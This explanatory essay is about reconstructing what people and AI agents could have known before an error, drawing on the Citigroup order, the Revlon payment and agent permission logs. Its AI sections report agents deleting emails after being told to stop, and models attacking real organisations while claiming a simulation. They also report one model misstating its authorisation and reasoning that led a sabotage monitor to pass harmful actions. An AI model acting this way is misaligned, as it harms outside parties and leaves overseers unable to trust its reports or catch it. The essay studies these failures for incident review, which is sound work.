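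The other team monitored trading across the firm for signs of disorderly markets. A filter removed 226 of the order's 234 CitiSmart suspension alerts before they reached the team's system. The team emailed the Electronic Execution desk about the incident at 09:31, some 20 minutes after the cancellation. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the problem by accident at 09:07, after opening a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, but it showed a negative exposure of $800 million, concentrated in European stocks and growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. The incident cost Citigroup $48 million.

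At 08:54 and again at 09:07, the trader compared a number on a screen with the number that should have been there. The first check missed the mistake because the screen was wrong, but the second caught it. This is some evidence that the trader would have caught the mistake at the first check if the price feed had been working, since the field would then have shown about $444 billion.

### The evidence that the mistake was in plain view

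The final confirmation is the strongest evidence that the error was visible at the time. It was a separate box with a short table that needed no scrolling, and its total was correct. That total was more than 3,000 times the $58 million of shares the trader wanted to sell. It was also about 180 times the exposure from the client's entire trade, so it could not have been a sensible hedge. The number of orders in the box was a second clue, because it had dropped from 349 to 291.

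Somebody in the trader's position might click "OK" anyway. The trader had already checked the size and got the expected answer, and had just dismissed a box that often appeared for routine reasons. Dekker would want a report to include this, because people tend to do what makes sense to them given what they know and are attending to. These circumstances explain why the trader did not take in the number, but a fair reconstruction also records that the number was there to be read.

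The other fields in PTE that showed the true total are weaker evidence. The information was on the screen, but neither regulator describes the size or position of those fields, or whether traders normally used them. The trader looked only at "Value at Benchmark". A reviewer who now sees the correct total in another field is in the same position as the manufacturer with its list of cockpit instruments.

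Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concludes that such a block would have prevented the incident, because PTE would have cancelled the whole basket. The London desk did have a hard block on any order above 95% of a stock's usual daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. If that block had applied to this basket, it too would have cancelled every order, though a similar limit would also have stopped a large order in 2018 that the firm fully intended. Citigroup added both hard blocks to the London desk's orders eleven days after the incident.

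These facts concern the choice of London's limits, which was a different decision from the trader's. The people who chose those limits never saw the order of 2 May, but for nine years they could have known that such mistakes happen and that their own firm already had a remedy. That supports the regulators' findings against the company. It does not help to establish how the order looked to the trader at 08:56, and using the New York limit to show that the trader should have noticed the mistake confuses the two decisions.

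### What each party could have known

The table applies the procedure to each chance to stop the order. "Plain" covers what someone looking at the right screen would have seen without searching.

| Party | Plain | Present but buried | Absent | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader checking the size | A value of −58,000,000 | The true total, in other fields | The true total in the field the trader used | Correct or abandon the order |
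| Trader at the warning box | 18 of the warnings | The other 693 | The total value of the basket | Cancel everything |
| Trader at the final confirmation | 291 orders worth about $196bn | Nothing reported | Nothing that the trader needed | Withhold the "OK" |
| PTE | The value of each order and of the basket | Not applicable | The intended amount, and a hard block on the total | Cancel orders for single stocks |
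| CitiSmart | The size and speed of the orders, and market prices | Not applicable | The intended amount | Suspend orders for single stocks |
| Electronic Execution desk | 284 alerts about large orders | Nothing reported | The intended amount | Call the trader |
| Team monitoring for disorderly markets | Eight suspension alerts | Nothing reported | The other 226 | Contact the execution desk |

The order could reasonably be called obviously wrong at the final confirmation, but not at the first check, where the trader looked at the size and found the expected number. The warning box falls between the two, and whether it made the error obvious depends on what its first 18 lines showed.

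The Electronic Execution desk is a less certain case. The PRA stresses that the screen showed that all 284 alerts, which arrived within six seconds, came from one desk and one trader. It concludes that somebody could have told the trader, who could have cancelled immediately. The notices do not report how many alerts the screen carried on an ordinary morning, or whether the person covering it had reason to look at it in those minutes. The alerts were plain to anybody watching the screen, but the failure may have been that nobody was watching it.

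The two computer systems had no record of the $58 million that the trader had in mind, but the basket's size alone was enough to identify a mistake. It was 111 times as large as the biggest basket that the New York desk could send. Many mistaken orders, including the one to delete 400 databases, can't be identified from their size alone.

### When the executing system is an AI agent

If an AI agent had built the basket, reviewers would need to reconstruct the agent's context rather than a screen. The context is the text and other data that the model received before each step. An instruction can appear in the conversation records but be missing from the context.

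Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told to. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Yue explains that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software summarises earlier material to make room, and that the agent lost the instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent then tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

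Anyone reading the whole conversation would see the instruction at once, but by Yue's account the model no longer had it, much as the price was missing in PTE. But the lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after the later commands to stop. To explain that, a reviewer would have to know whether those messages had entered the context before the model chose its next action.

OpenClaw's own files might not settle the question. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk before and after each action to find the traces it left. Its session transcripts were detailed, with the user's messages, each tool call with its arguments and result, and markers where compaction had taken place. But OpenClaw did not store the context it had assembled for the model. It also deleted its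 runtime logs after 24 hours, so they would be gone before a review that began two weeks later.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that investigators need and recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents keep them. Most of their list fits the questions that the Citigroup case raised:

| What the reviewers need to establish | Records |
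|---|---|
| What information existed | The state of each tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping basket |
| What the model had in view | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's prompts, retrieved documents, tool outputs and error messages |
| What it made of them | The model's reasoning traces, responses and attempted actions |
| What it could do | The tools available, the permissions and accounts behind them, and how the agent obtained access |
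| Which system acted | The exact version of the model and of the surrounding software, with settings such as the random seed |

Each record should have a timestamp, for the same reason that the minutes mattered on 2 May. The records must also separate what was in the prompt from what was true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, when they were connected to the internet.

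Reasoning traces look like the most valuable item, because no regulator could read the Citigroup trader's thoughts at the final confirmation, but they are also among the least dependable. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw could store only what the model's provider returned, which for some leading models was a summary. Ezell and colleagues add that even a full trace does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action. A mention of the $196 billion total in a trace is good evidence that the model noticed the figure, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model overlooked it.

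Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, tested how much of a decision can be rebuilt from the trace formats of six widely used agent platforms and protocols. By the strictest measure, completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and reasoning was the one gap that did not depend on the format. In this small pilot, one person classified one demonstration example per format, so the percentages may not hold for real deployments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log reasoning in some detail, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

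*Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that different vendors may each hold part of a trace, and that details of how an agent produced an output often disappear when somebody copies the output into an email or a ticket. If the company that approved a payment and the company that executed it keep separate logs, neither may be able to show what information the other's agent could see.

Companies have to decide what to keep before they know whether they will need it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the provider would store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

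An agent given the same input twice may act differently, so, as Gruber and Hilgert note, even a complete record of its inputs does not guarantee a single explanation of its output. The Citigroup logs did not have this limit, because PTE would cancel an order above $2 billion every time.

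## Using reactions recorded before the error was known: the Citibank payment to Revlon's lenders

A reconstruction like that of the share order shows what people could have seen, but not how they interpreted it. The best evidence of that is what they wrote before they learned of the error. Hindsight can't have affected those messages, but it can distort the memories a witness relies on when testifying months later. Such messages are hard to find because few people write down that an instruction looks normal, but the lawsuit over Citibank's mistaken payment brought an unusually good set to light.

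### How Citibank came to pay off the loan

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon took out a seven-year loan of $1.8 billion from a group of lenders. Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them nearly $900 million, mostly its own money. The amount matched, to the penny, the principal and interest they were owed.

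*Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, explains how an interest payment could also send out the principal. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a newer one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest due so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the loan as fully repaid and then rebuild it for the remaining lenders. The principal, about $894 million, was supposed to go to a "wash account" inside the bank, but Flexcube sent payments out of the bank unless someone overrode that default.

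Three people reviewed the entry. Keeping the principal inside the bank required changing three fields, and the staff changed only one, according to the trial judge's ruling, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (Furman, 2021). Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount, and some money, the interest, was supposed to leave. The senior manager who gave final approval wrote that the entry looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account.

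That email is a reaction recorded before the error was known. The manager knew what was meant to happen and believed it was happening, but misunderstood what the settings would do, so a general wariness of large payments would not have helped. The lenders, by contrast, could see the money but not the intention behind it.

### What the lenders wrote before and after the recall

Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*. Investment firms managing the other lenders' money refused to return the rest, which was more than $500 million, and Citibank sued.

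Under New York law, people usually have to return money they receive by mistake. But under the "discharge for value" rule, a creditor can sometimes keep a mistaken payment of a debt if it had no notice of the mistake. The court therefore had to decide how the payment looked when it arrived, which is much the same question an incident review has to answer.

Furman found that the firms had reasonably believed the payment was intentional. The messages were important evidence. Those sent before Citibank's recall notices contained no sign that anybody at the firms suspected a mistake, and people who noticed the money took it for a repayment. After the notices arrived, employees of one firm, HPS, joked about the error in a chat. One felt sorry for whoever had made it, and someone suggested that a dog had hit the keyboard.

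The jokes show that HPS staff were willing to write frankly about a blunder, so if they had suspected one before the recall, somebody would probably have mentioned it. Within a day, hindsight had made a payment that nobody had questioned seem absurd, and a reviewer who read only the later messages might conclude that everyone had found it absurd from the start.

Silence suggests that people did not suspect a mistake, but they may have missed good reasons to suspect one. The firms also had a motive not to investigate closely, because they had just been repaid in full for loans that were trading at 20% to 30% of their face amount.

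A complaint filed before the recall also counts against the firms. All but one of them had been preparing for some time to sue Revlon and Citibank over a refinancing in May 2020, and they had authorised the lawsuit by 10 August. The complaint, filed about twenty hours after the payment, alleged that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion and still asked for the loan to be repaid early. The lawyers may not have heard about the money, so the filing doesn't show that the firms disbelieved the payment. But it does show that they already thought Revlon was unable to pay, before the recall could influence their judgment.

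Furman also relied on the lack of a precedent for such a mistake. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to believe that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had made an error of nearly $1 billion. The exact match between the payment and the debt also suggested that the payment was intentional, since a typing error would be unlikely to produce the right amount for every lender.

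The claim about precedent was weaker than it sounded. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) mentions a brief to the appeal court that listed five mistaken wire transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars. The list covers only mistakes that became public, and a bank that quickly recovers its money has little reason to announce one. The error therefore had precedents if one counts any huge mistaken payment, though the accidental repayment of an entire loan may have been new.

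### Why the appeal court disagreed

In September 2022 three appeal judges overturned the ruling. Judge Leval, who wrote the main opinion, took most of the facts almost word for word from Furman. Leval and Furman disagreed mainly about what those facts should have meant to the firms.

Leval relied on several warning signs. Under the loan agreement, Revlon had to give written notice before repaying early, and Citibank had to pass it on promptly, but the lenders had received none. Leval called the missing notice "a substantial red flag", Courthouse News reports. Revlon also appeared to be deeply insolvent, and the loan was not due for another three years. Leval wrote that a prudent investor would have been astonished that Revlon could find nearly $1 billion, in a passage reproduced by SDNY Blog's *Second Circuit*. Checking that the amount matched the debt was a reasonable first step, but not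 a sufficient inquiry.

The background section of the opinion contains two more reasons for doubt. Revlon had borrowed $815 million in the May refinancing, but about $424 million of that went on other debts. The remainder would have covered less than half of the loan's principal, even if Revlon had spent none of it. And four days before the payment, Revlon had offered to exchange some other notes for new ones to stop the loan from falling due early, which it would not have needed to do if it was about to pay off the loan.

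All these facts existed before the money arrived, so the court wasn't using information that came later. Hindsight could still have affected which facts seemed important, as it did in Fischhoff's experiment, because an appeal judge who knows that a payment was a mistake will find the missing notice easier to pick out. There was also evidence on the other side, including a May certificate in which Revlon stated that it was solvent. But the firms had stressed Revlon's insolvency in their own complaint before anyone knew of a mistake, which is a good answer to the worry about hindsight.

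Under Leval's test, a recipient has no notice of the mistake if the suspicions are so remote that a prudent person could ignore them. If a prudent person would inquire, to avoid the loss they would suffer if the payment proved mistaken, the law treats the recipient as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The standard is objective, so an honest belief that the payment was genuine is not enough, as the law firm Kelley Drye's *What Inquiring Minds Should Have Known* explains. Leval thought the doubts would have led a prudent investor to telephone Citibank, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022).

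The court had a second, independent reason for its decision. The loan was not yet due, so the lenders had no right to the principal in August 2020, however the payment looked. Citibank's win alone therefore doesn't establish that the mistake was visible. Park's separate opinion agreeing with the result, *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), describes discharge for value as a narrow exception to the rule that people must return mistaken payments. Law360 reports that Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by December 2022.

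### Comparing two unlikely explanations

The firms had received a surprising payment, and every explanation for it was unlikely. Furman was right that the rarity of such errors made a mistake less likely, but the firms needed to compare the chance of an accidental repayment with the chance that a company in Revlon's condition would repay early, in full and without notice.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each year agents accidentally pay off 1 loan in 100,000, healthy borrowers choose to repay 1 in 10 early, and borrowers who look insolvent choose to repay 1 in 1,000 early. When a borrower does choose to repay, suppose the agent forgets to pass on the notice 1 time in 100. An accidental repayment always comes without notice.

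| What the lender knows | Intended repayments per 100,000 loans | Accidental repayments per 100,000 loans | Chance that the payment is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The borrower is healthy | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| The borrower looks insolvent | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| The borrower looks insolvent, and there was no notice | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The error is equally rare in every row. Only the competing explanation changes, and that is enough to take an error from far-fetched to as likely as not.

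The exact match does little to distinguish an intended repayment from the kind of accident that happened. It rules out most typing errors, but when software pays off a whole loan by accident, the amount always matches.

Nobody knows the true rates. If accidental repayments were a thousand times rarer than in the table, the last figure would be about 0.1%, and Furman's view of the probabilities would look sound. Five publicised transfers of various kinds are not enough to show whether the table's rate or the lower one is closer to the truth. "Borderline irrational" seems too strong at either rate, because it reflects how rarely banks make such mistakes but not how rarely insolvent companies repay loans early.

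Whether the firms should have called Citibank is easier to judge. A call takes little effort, and with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, even a small chance of error would justify one. Kelley Drye adds that any inquiry to Citibank would have revealed the error immediately. The firms could reasonably have thought that the payment was probably intended and still have been wrong not to ask. On this reading, Furman's finding about what they believed is compatible with Leval's finding about what they should have done.

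An incident review can likewise conclude both that an order was probably fine and that somebody should have queried it, and neither conclusion implies that the order was obviously wrong.

### What AI models wrote before the outcome was known

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which leaves a record comparable to the lenders' messages. Anthropic used such records in its September 2026 assessment of the four incidents in which models were wrongly told that they had no internet access. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target in a cybersecurity test, but they took harmful actions against real organisations. The misleading part of the instruction was the operator's statement about internet access, and the reviewers wanted to know whether the models had noticed that it was false.

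| Model | What it wrote about its surroundings | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | One website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet" | One step later, that it was probably in a simulation |
| An internal research model | The security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast | That it was in a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
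| Claude Opus 4.7 | The website and its users were real | That they were part of the exercise anyway |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines might belong to somebody unrelated (in 1% of its recorded thoughts) | That they were part of the exercise |

Anthropic took the models' statements largely at face value in its first report on three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue with the task.

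One reason for the change was a test that resembles a blind reading. Researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said this about only 1%. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. For the research model, in the period when it was debating whether the internet was real, the fresh copies judged 66% of the results to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original run.

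This is good evidence that context changed how the models read the results, but weaker evidence that the results were obviously real. Anthropic does not report showing the fresh copies results from genuine simulations, so nobody can tell how often they would have mistaken those for real ones. If they would have called 10% of simulated results real, a verdict of "real" is strong evidence, because real results would receive it about eight times as often. At 70%, it is almost no evidence.

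The comparison differs from the original situation in two other ways. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly about realism, while the original models had to raise the question themselves. The copies also lacked the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was false, but the original models had some reason to trust it, especially since many of Anthropic's training environments really are simulations. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the original models reasonably relied on misleading information.

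Anthropic did compare the model's behavior under simulated evidence. It edited the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to a harmful plan, adding signs that the surroundings were either real or fake, and let the model continue. Signs of reality raised the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, while with signs of fakery it almost never said so. The model could evidently use such clues, yet it went ahead in about 45% of continuations either way. In one of these, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

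Anthropic also built new exercises that really were simulated. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those runs it treated its surroundings as at least partly fake. Since it was right about that, these exercises can't show how well it distinguishes a real setting from a simulated one.

As with the Citibank payment, whether something was a mistake is a separate question from whether it was worth checking. At one point in the transcript, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was a real outside system, and it answered 5%. Even if that estimate had been reasonable, a 5% chance of harming strangers was worth checking. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. When the researchers added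 a line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative.

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, and further signs of this did not change its behaviour. When asked whether it was authorised to continue, it said yes 75% of the time, but when the researchers then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it did not. A reviewer who checked only whether Opus 4.7 had noticed that the target was real would have missed the problem with permission.

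### How far to trust the written reasoning

Reasoning that a model wrote at the time is free of hindsight, but it may leave out doubts the model had. Anthropic looked for such doubts with tools that attempt to translate a model's internal activity into words. It found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools' output is sometimes made up.

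Questioning the model afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when told its answer was a private note the operators would not read. Its answers also changed with the wording of the questions. A reviewer should therefore keep the model's later answers separate from what it wrote during the run, as with a human witness.

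A single transcript may also be unrepresentative. In the original transcript, the research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. It never backed off when the company's name and other details were changed to look fictional. The sign that the company was real made a difference but usually wasn't enough to stop the attack, and the original transcript alone would have given a much more favourable impression.

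A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reviews it. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to an AI monitor that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the model's reasoning was left out, but only about 1% when it was included, because the repeated claims about a simulation led it to treat the activity as permitted. The order of reading could matter for the same reason, so a reviewer would do well to judge the actions and their results before reading the model's explanation.

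## Counting the unusual instructions that were intended

Furman, the trial judge in the Citibank case, thought the lenders had good reason to trust the payment because no bank had made such a mistake before. That argument counts past mistakes, but a panel judging whether an instruction was anomalous also has to count similar instructions that people gave on purpose. The order to delete 400 databases stood out if the hosting company's operators had deliberately deleted more than 300 only once in five years, but not if they had done so sixty times, however much damage the order caused.

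With good logs, the search may take an afternoon. The hard parts are deciding which earlier instructions count as similar and finding out whether their authors meant them.

### Deciding which instructions are similar

In another invented case, a company's treasury team pays a supplier $40 million instead of $4 million. The reviewers count how many payments of at least $40 million the company made in the previous three years.

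| Comparison class | Payments in the class | $40 million or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 1,200,000 | 600 | 0.05% |
| Payments of at least $1 million | 12,000 | 600 | 5% |
| Payments by the treasury team | 3,000 | 450 | 15% |
| Payments by the treasury team in the last week of a quarter | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Payments by the treasury team to suppliers | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

Each row accurately describes the payment, whether as a one-in-2,000 event, something the team does about three times a week, or something it has done twice in three years.

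The class of all payments is hard to manipulate, and it suits a check that can see only the amount. But most payments are salaries and small bills, so this class makes every large payment look alarming. Setting a minimum size removes the small bills, though the minimum is arbitrary, and raising it from $1 million to $20 million would make the $40 million payment look far more ordinary. Comparing the payment with others by the same team takes into account that the team's job is to move large sums, but a checker could have done this only with access to the team's history.

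The supplier row is the most relevant because it compares payments with the same purpose, but it also rests on the fewest large payments. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, and reliability here depends on the number of payments. If the true rate of mistakes is *p*, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If all 450 large treasury payments were correct, the rate is therefore probably below 0.7%, but two correct supplier payments can't rule out a rate as high as 78%.

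Hindsight can also bias the choice of a narrower class. A reviewer could compare the deletion order only with orders that covered about 400 databases, came from a pasted list, cited old test copies and contained identifiers beginning "px7". No earlier order would match, but any order is unique if described in enough detail, and this reviewer would probably not have thought of "px7" without knowing the outcome. It is safer if someone who doesn't know what happened chooses the class, using features the checker could see, before anyone runs the search. Where two or three classes seem reasonable, the review should report the count for each. If the counts differ as much as those in the rows above, "anomalous" needs a qualification such as "for a supplier payment".

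US stock exchanges have to choose comparison classes in advance for thousands of shares. Under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rules, a share can't trade too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is generally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very low-priced shares. If the best bid reaches the top of the band, or the best offer reaches the bottom, a 15-second "limit state" begins. Trading pauses for five minutes unless somebody takes up or cancels the quote within those 15 seconds. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states, of which 11.1% led to a pause.

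How unusual a limit state is depends on the share and the time of day. About 1,010 large companies' shares had 21 limit states a day between them, while some 4,430 smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more had 251. The smaller companies' shares entered limit states nearly three times as often per share, although their price band was twice as wide for most of the day. The first 15 minutes of trading, about 4% of the day, produced 16% of all limit states. Someone who judged small companies' prices at 9:35 by how large companies trade at noon would label many ordinary prices anomalous.

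A bad comparison can also hide a mistake. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), in which the US securities regulator published an exchange's new rules, describes an invented company whose shares close at $5 before it merges every ten shares into one. Each new share should be worth about $50. If the first trade still happens at $5, the permitted band becomes $4.50 to $5.50, and sales at a tenth of the proper price look normal. The exchange's rules let an officer replace the faulty $5 reference price.

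Comparison classes also go out of date. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup's Electronic Execution desk raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price move to a 15% move. The PRA found that nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the mistaken share order of May 2022. A count that covers only a few exceptional months can go out of date in the same way.

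### What exchanges count as a mistaken trade

The obvious way to estimate a base rate for share orders is to divide the number of erroneous trades that exchanges record by the total number of trades. Taken at face value, some of these records suggest that mistakes hardly ever happen. The LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* page, which lists quarterly reports on "clearly erroneous executions" in US shares, has the entry "No CEEs occurred" for the last quarter of 2024. MIAX Futures' *Error Trade Log* (2026), from a US futures exchange, showed no reviews on 13 March 2026.

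But the definition of a mistake in these records differs from a reviewer's. The US test for a clearly erroneous trade generally compares the trade's price with a reference price, regardless of what the trader intended. Under rules the SEC published in 2022, trades inside the price bands stand except in rare cases. So if a trader sells ten times too many shares at a normal price, the sale isn't counted.

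Such mistakes can be large. IOSCO's *Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a consultation report by the international body of securities regulators, describes a London dealer who entered orders for nearly £300 million of shares in 2001, apparently meaning about £3 million. The orders led to several thousand trades, and the FTSE 100 fell by almost 2.5% during the closing auction. A single share could fall by that much within five minutes and still be inside today's US price bands.

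Other rules also keep mistakes out of the figures. IOSCO notes that some exchanges prefer to let trades stand even when everyone agrees they were errors, so that traders can rely on completed deals and have a reason to take care. The Tokyo Stock Exchange may cancel the trades from an erroneous order only if they would be extremely difficult to settle and could disrupt the market, and normally only if they cover more than 20% of a company's listed shares. SGX, the Singapore exchange, charges the firm that made the error a non-refundable S$1,000 for each case the exchange agrees to review, which gives firms a reason to accept a small loss without reporting it.

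The records also include trades that nobody entered by mistake. In July 2003 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange voided about 600 transactions after automatic sell orders, working as their owners had instructed, triggered one another.

The counts depend on the rules for undoing trades, so they are a poor guide to trends in human error. In 2013 the magazine The Trade reported that an official at FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, had cited an 89% fall in clearly erroneous trades since early 2008. The figures came from unpublished data, and the official attributed part of the fall to the new price limits. SEC economists measured cancelled trades and found no reduction under the price limits compared with the earlier circuit breakers. The two findings cover different periods and may both be right.

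A broader definition gives a very different result. The industry's trade body surveyed credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, and counted trades whose details staff later had to correct. Mondo Visione reported that these made up 9% of trades in the 2005 survey, down from 18%. According to Finextra's *Trading errors soar in credit derivatives market*, the share then rose to about one in five among US banks. Most people would not call a corrected contract date a disaster, and some of the corrections reflected real changes to the deal.

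So published "error rates" range from zero in a quarter to one trade in five. None of these figures shows how many strange-looking orders traders placed on purpose. An exchange can see an order's size and price, but usually only the firm that sent it can find out what the trader meant.

The count of intended unusual orders matters when somebody might plausibly have wanted the order in question, but a few orders are so extreme that nobody needs it. SEBI, the Indian securities regulator, cites a November 2012 order for index futures on the Stockholm exchange worth about 460 trillion kronor, or 131 times Sweden's annual economic output. No trader could have meant to place that order or Citigroup's $444 billion basket.

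### A huge order that Citigroup meant to place

In May 2018, Citigroup's London business handled an unusual instruction that was intended. A client wanted to move its holdings in three companies from another bank to Citigroup. To do this, Citigroup would buy and sell the same number of shares simultaneously, at the day's closing price. For one of the companies, that meant 3,516,027 shares, one and a half times the number traded on an average day.

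The order was extraordinarily large compared with ordinary orders in that company's shares. It was well above both volume limits that the London desk used in 2022, the 30% warning and the 95% hard block. But it was that large because it was meant to move the client's whole holding, and the matching sale meant that the client's overall position would not change. The order may have been unremarkable compared with other transfers of this kind, though a checker would have had to know that the purchase and the sale belonged together to see that.

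According to the PRA, the exchange rejected both halves of the order that afternoon because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order. The Electronic Execution desk saw the rejected purchase but did not notice the rejected sale until after the closing auction. The desk's monitoring system neither linked the two orders nor put the largest alerts first. The trader had not told the desk about the arrangement.

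The desk split the purchase in two to get under the limit. Only the first part, 2 million shares with no maximum price, reached the auction in time, and no matching sale went in. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

A size limit had stopped an order that the client and the bank both wanted, and the loss came from the attempt to put half of it through. Stopping an unusual order can therefore lead to harm. But one case can't show how often such orders arrive, and this one is on record only because it went wrong.

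After the 2022 incident, Citigroup lowered its hard block on orders in a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The incident shows that the old limit let through far too much. To judge the new one, the firm would need to know how many orders between $250 million and $2 billion its traders had placed deliberately in earlier years.

### Why approval is a poor measure of intention

Many systems ask for confirmation before they carry out a risky instruction, and their logs record the answer. These confirmations are not a reliable count of intended instructions, because people confirm for many reasons, including to dismiss the prompt.

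Some of the best measurements of how often unusual instructions are intended come from medicine. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and doctors can override most of the warnings. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of the overrides to be appropriate.

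Judged by override rates alone, warnings about a patient's allergies and warnings about kidney function would have seemed equally useless. Prescribers overrode about 77% of the allergy warnings and 78% of the kidney warnings, but the reviewers approved of 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

These audits assessed whether the prescription was appropriate, not whether the doctor meant to write it. A doctor who overrides a kidney warning may intend the dose and be wrong about its safety. In an incident review, that is an error of judgement rather than a mistaken instruction, but a study of overrides can mix the two.

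AI coding agents now produce similar data on a large scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The gap suggests that people read plans but approve commands without reading them, though the percentages alone don't prove it. Most commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and the user may reject it only because they want a different design.

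An experiment separates these explanations better. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer with live systems. Even so, if people approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands and 97% of commands overall, an approval in the log is weak evidence that they intended what the command did.

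The log also omits many instructions that users were happy to allow. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. A command from one of those sessions has no individual approval on record, but the user may have wanted it as much as any other.

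Sometimes the user approved only part of what the agent did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

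Anthropic's automated checker, a model that decides whether such actions may go ahead, has the same difficulty. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but had interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not mention overwriting the code's history. A reviewer counting intended deletions should likewise ask whether the author meant to delete those particular branches, not whether they wanted something deleted.

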